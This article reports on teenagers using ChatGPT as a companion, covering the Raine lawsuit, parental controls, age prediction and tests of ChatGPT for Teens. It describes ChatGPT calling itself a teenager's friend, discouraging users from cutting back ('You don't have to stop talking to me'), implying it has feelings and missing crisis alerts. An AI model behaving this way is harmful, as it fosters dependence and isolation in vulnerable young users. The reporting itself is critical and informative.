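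Of the 758 surveyed teenagers who used companions, a third had chosen one over a person for a serious conversation, according to a presentation by Michael Robb of Common Sense Media. That is about a quarter of everyone surveyed, and it is better evidence about friendship than the share who had used companions. Yet in November, Common Sense Media (2025) wrote that "three in four teens use AI for companionship". If that figure came from the same survey, the statement presents having tried a companion as habitual use.

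The JED Foundation, a youth mental health organisation, asked middle and high school students more directly what they use AI for, in a survey that Nonalgorithmic describes. It found that 57% used AI when they felt sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed, but only 12% used it for friendship or companionship. Students who used it for companionship or while struggling also reported more loneliness, anxiety and depression. The researchers caution that this is an association, since lonely children may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. Neither survey's figures are about ChatGPT alone.

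### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI for wrongful death that August. They allege that ChatGPT became his "closest confidant", as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, says the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts and isolated him from his family.

In one exchange in the court records, Adam wrote that ChatGPT was his only friend, except perhaps his brother. In the part of the reply that PolitiFact quotes, ChatGPT said that Adam's brother had met only the version of Adam that Adam let him see, and described itself as "Still listening. Still your friend." The family released only portions of the transcripts, so the public can't tell how typical this reply was.

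OpenAI promised parental controls within days of the lawsuit, according to a Verge report that the Tech Oversight Project (2025) reprinted. In its answer to the court that November, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death, argued that he had misused ChatGPT, and pointed out that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. But a chatbot can do that and still respond badly in between. In *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage, "Treat us like adults"*, Edelson told Ars Technica that some of OpenAI's changes were helpful but came "far too late".

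### Why safeguards can weaken in long conversations

After the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab found the same problem that November when they tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. Dupré's *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens* quotes their report, which said the chatbots had got better at handling explicit mentions of suicide, but "performance degraded dramatically" in longer conversations like the ones teenagers really have.

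The likely reason is that a model bases each reply on the developer's instructions and the whole conversation so far. After hundreds of messages, most of that text is conversation, and a long run of warm, agreeable replies from the chatbot makes another one more probable. Warning signs may also be scattered across many messages, none of them alarming on its own.

Even if a safeguard never weakened, it would have more chances to fail in a longer conversation, just as an agent has more chances to fail when a booking takes more steps.

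### Parental controls, step by step

OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* set out the plan for parental controls in September 2025. A parent emails an invitation to a teenager aged 13 or over, who has to accept it before their accounts are linked. The parent can then turn off features such as memory and choose hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT. If OpenAI's system detects that the teenager is in acute distress, the company notifies the parent. In a rare emergency, if it can't reach the parent, it may contact the police.

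Linking doesn't let parents read the conversations, as TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards — but Safety Gaps Remain* explains. This gives teenagers some privacy, but parents then depend on the alerts. In a November 2025 test, Common Sense Media waited 24 hours or more for alerts after sending explicit messages about suicide and self-harm, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*.

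A teenager can also unlink the accounts. The parent gets a notice if that happens, but not if the teenager opens a second account or uses ChatGPT without logging in, two of the workarounds experts described to Consumer Reports. One of its interviewees objected that the controls make parents responsible for risks the company should have removed. That objection is stronger if most parents never set the controls up. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, write that most families either didn't understand or didn't adopt parental controls for social media.

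### When OpenAI gets a user's age wrong

OpenAI began using age prediction in January 2026 to protect teenagers whose parents do nothing. A model estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the age they gave, how old their account is, when they use it and what they talk about. Sam Altman had promised in a post quoted in *OpenAI policy for teens* (2025) that if there was doubt, "we'll play it safe and default to the under-18 experience".

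An adult whom the system takes for a teenager gets the restricted version and can leave it by proving their age to an outside identity-checking company. A teenager whom it takes for an adult gets the ordinary version, and probably nobody notices. Making the system quicker to suspect that someone is a minor reduces the second error but increases the first. Suppose that minors hold a share *m* of accounts, and that the system catches a share *c* of them but also misjudges a share *e* of adults. Then the share of restricted accounts that belong to adults is

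*e*(1 − *m*) / (*e*(1 − *m*) + *cm*)

If 10% of users are minors, and ChatGPT restricts 90% of minors' accounts and mistakenly restricts 5% of adults' accounts (all invented figures), then a third of the restricted accounts belong to adults, and one minor in ten still gets the adult version.

Adult users were already angry about restrictions in September 2025, and the Ars Technica headline quoted their complaint, "Treat us like adults." They have a point about privacy, since someone who has done nothing wrong may have to identify themselves to an outside company to regain access. But an adult can at least appeal. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* asked that autumn about the opposite case, in which the system takes a 13-year-old for an adult, and what level of accuracy would be good enough.

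Common Sense Media's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, later tested that case in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Some said that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen version. The testers were only imitating children, and a week is a short time for a system that analyzes users' habits. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with Altman's promise, because a user who says they are 13 has surely created some doubt.

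### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It is a group of settings, not a separate app, that OpenAI turns on for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) promised reminders to take breaks, alerts to parents about eating disorders, and Study Hours, when new chats open in a tutoring mode. On the subject of Estes's headline, it said that ChatGPT would not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it had feelings.

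The Youth AI Safety Institute had tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts that summer, and it ran the same prompts again after the launch. It used more than 4,000 prompts in all. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that ChatGPT should respond to 201 of the mental health prompts with a referral to some kind of help.

| Replies to those 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
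| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is only about six prompts and could be chance. The falls in mentions of hotlines and in urgent language are larger, but OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings aren't necessarily the cause. Clinicians judged much of the advice sound, and ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay in the main set of prompts. The institute still rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it for now.

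Nearly all of ChatGPT's replies to these crisis prompts had contained a question before the launch, but only 13% did afterwards. Dropping questions makes a chatbot less likely to prolong a conversation, but some of them had been safety checks, such as whether the teenager felt faint. The institute criticised this loss and also the invitations to keep chatting, which remained. The two criticisms are consistent, because a question like "Are you safe right now?" can reveal an emergency, which an offer to keep chatting usually can't.

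Little had changed in how ChatGPT handled friendship. Both before and after the launch, when a tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied "You don't have to stop talking to me". It gave its favourite colour as "Probably deep blue" and told a tester with a crush on it that they could keep chatting in a friendly way. It reliably suggested turning to a trusted adult when a tester described a risk from another person, but rarely did so when the possible problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT. A year on, OpenAI had adopted much of Estes's position as a rule, but ChatGPT often broke it.

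The test of parental alerts is harder to interpret. Testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and held explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but none of these conversations triggered an alert. OpenAI then told the institute that accounts had to be linked for about three hours before alerts could work, which it hadn't made clear to parents. Only some of the test accounts had been linked for that long. The institute thinks alerts depend on a long history of worrying conversations, because the only alerts it received were for accounts with weeks of such conversations. The three-hour rule may explain some of the missing alerts, but it also means that a parent who links accounts during a crisis would get no alerts for the first few hours.

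OpenAI disputed the findings and said the testing didn't reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). Other companies' models have similar weaknesses. Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that models from nine providers failed in nearly half of the scenarios on average.

### Laws and supervised use

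Quartz's *ChatGPT has come to its YouTube moment* reports that California's governor vetoed sweeping protections for minors in 2025. He signed a narrower law, Senate Bill 243, which requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind known minors every three hours to take a break. Such reminders depend on the chatbot counting time properly. In the institute's tests, ChatGPT's break reminders appeared only in very long single chats, and testers who spent three hours switching between chats got none.

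OpenAI argues that teenagers should have access to AI with safeguards. Its head of youth well-being, Lauren Jonas, told Semafor for *AI companies move to protect teens* (2026) that teenagers mainly use AI for schoolwork. Common Sense Media partly agrees. It quotes its director of AI programs, Robbie Torney, as saying in autumn 2025 that ChatGPT had become safer and could be valuable for learning, but that teenagers shouldn't use it for companionship or mental health advice. Estes's headline similarly objects to children being friends with ChatGPT, but not to their using it for homework.

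The homework tools need supervision too. When the institute's testers asked for a finished assignment with the tutoring mode off, ChatGPT usually suggested using the mode, but it completed the assignment in all 80 attempts. During Study Hours, a teenager could leave the tutoring mode by deleting one word from the message box.

Chang, a doctor at the children's hospital CHOC, lets his daughters use AI only while he helps them. That is much less practical with a 16-year-old who has a phone than with a ten-year-old. For older children, experts quoted in OPB's *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (2025) recommend giving the child their own account, which parental controls require, and limiting use at night. They also recommend talking openly about which chatbots the child uses, because researchers have found children using 88 AI platforms and ChatGPT's controls only cover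 ChatGPT.
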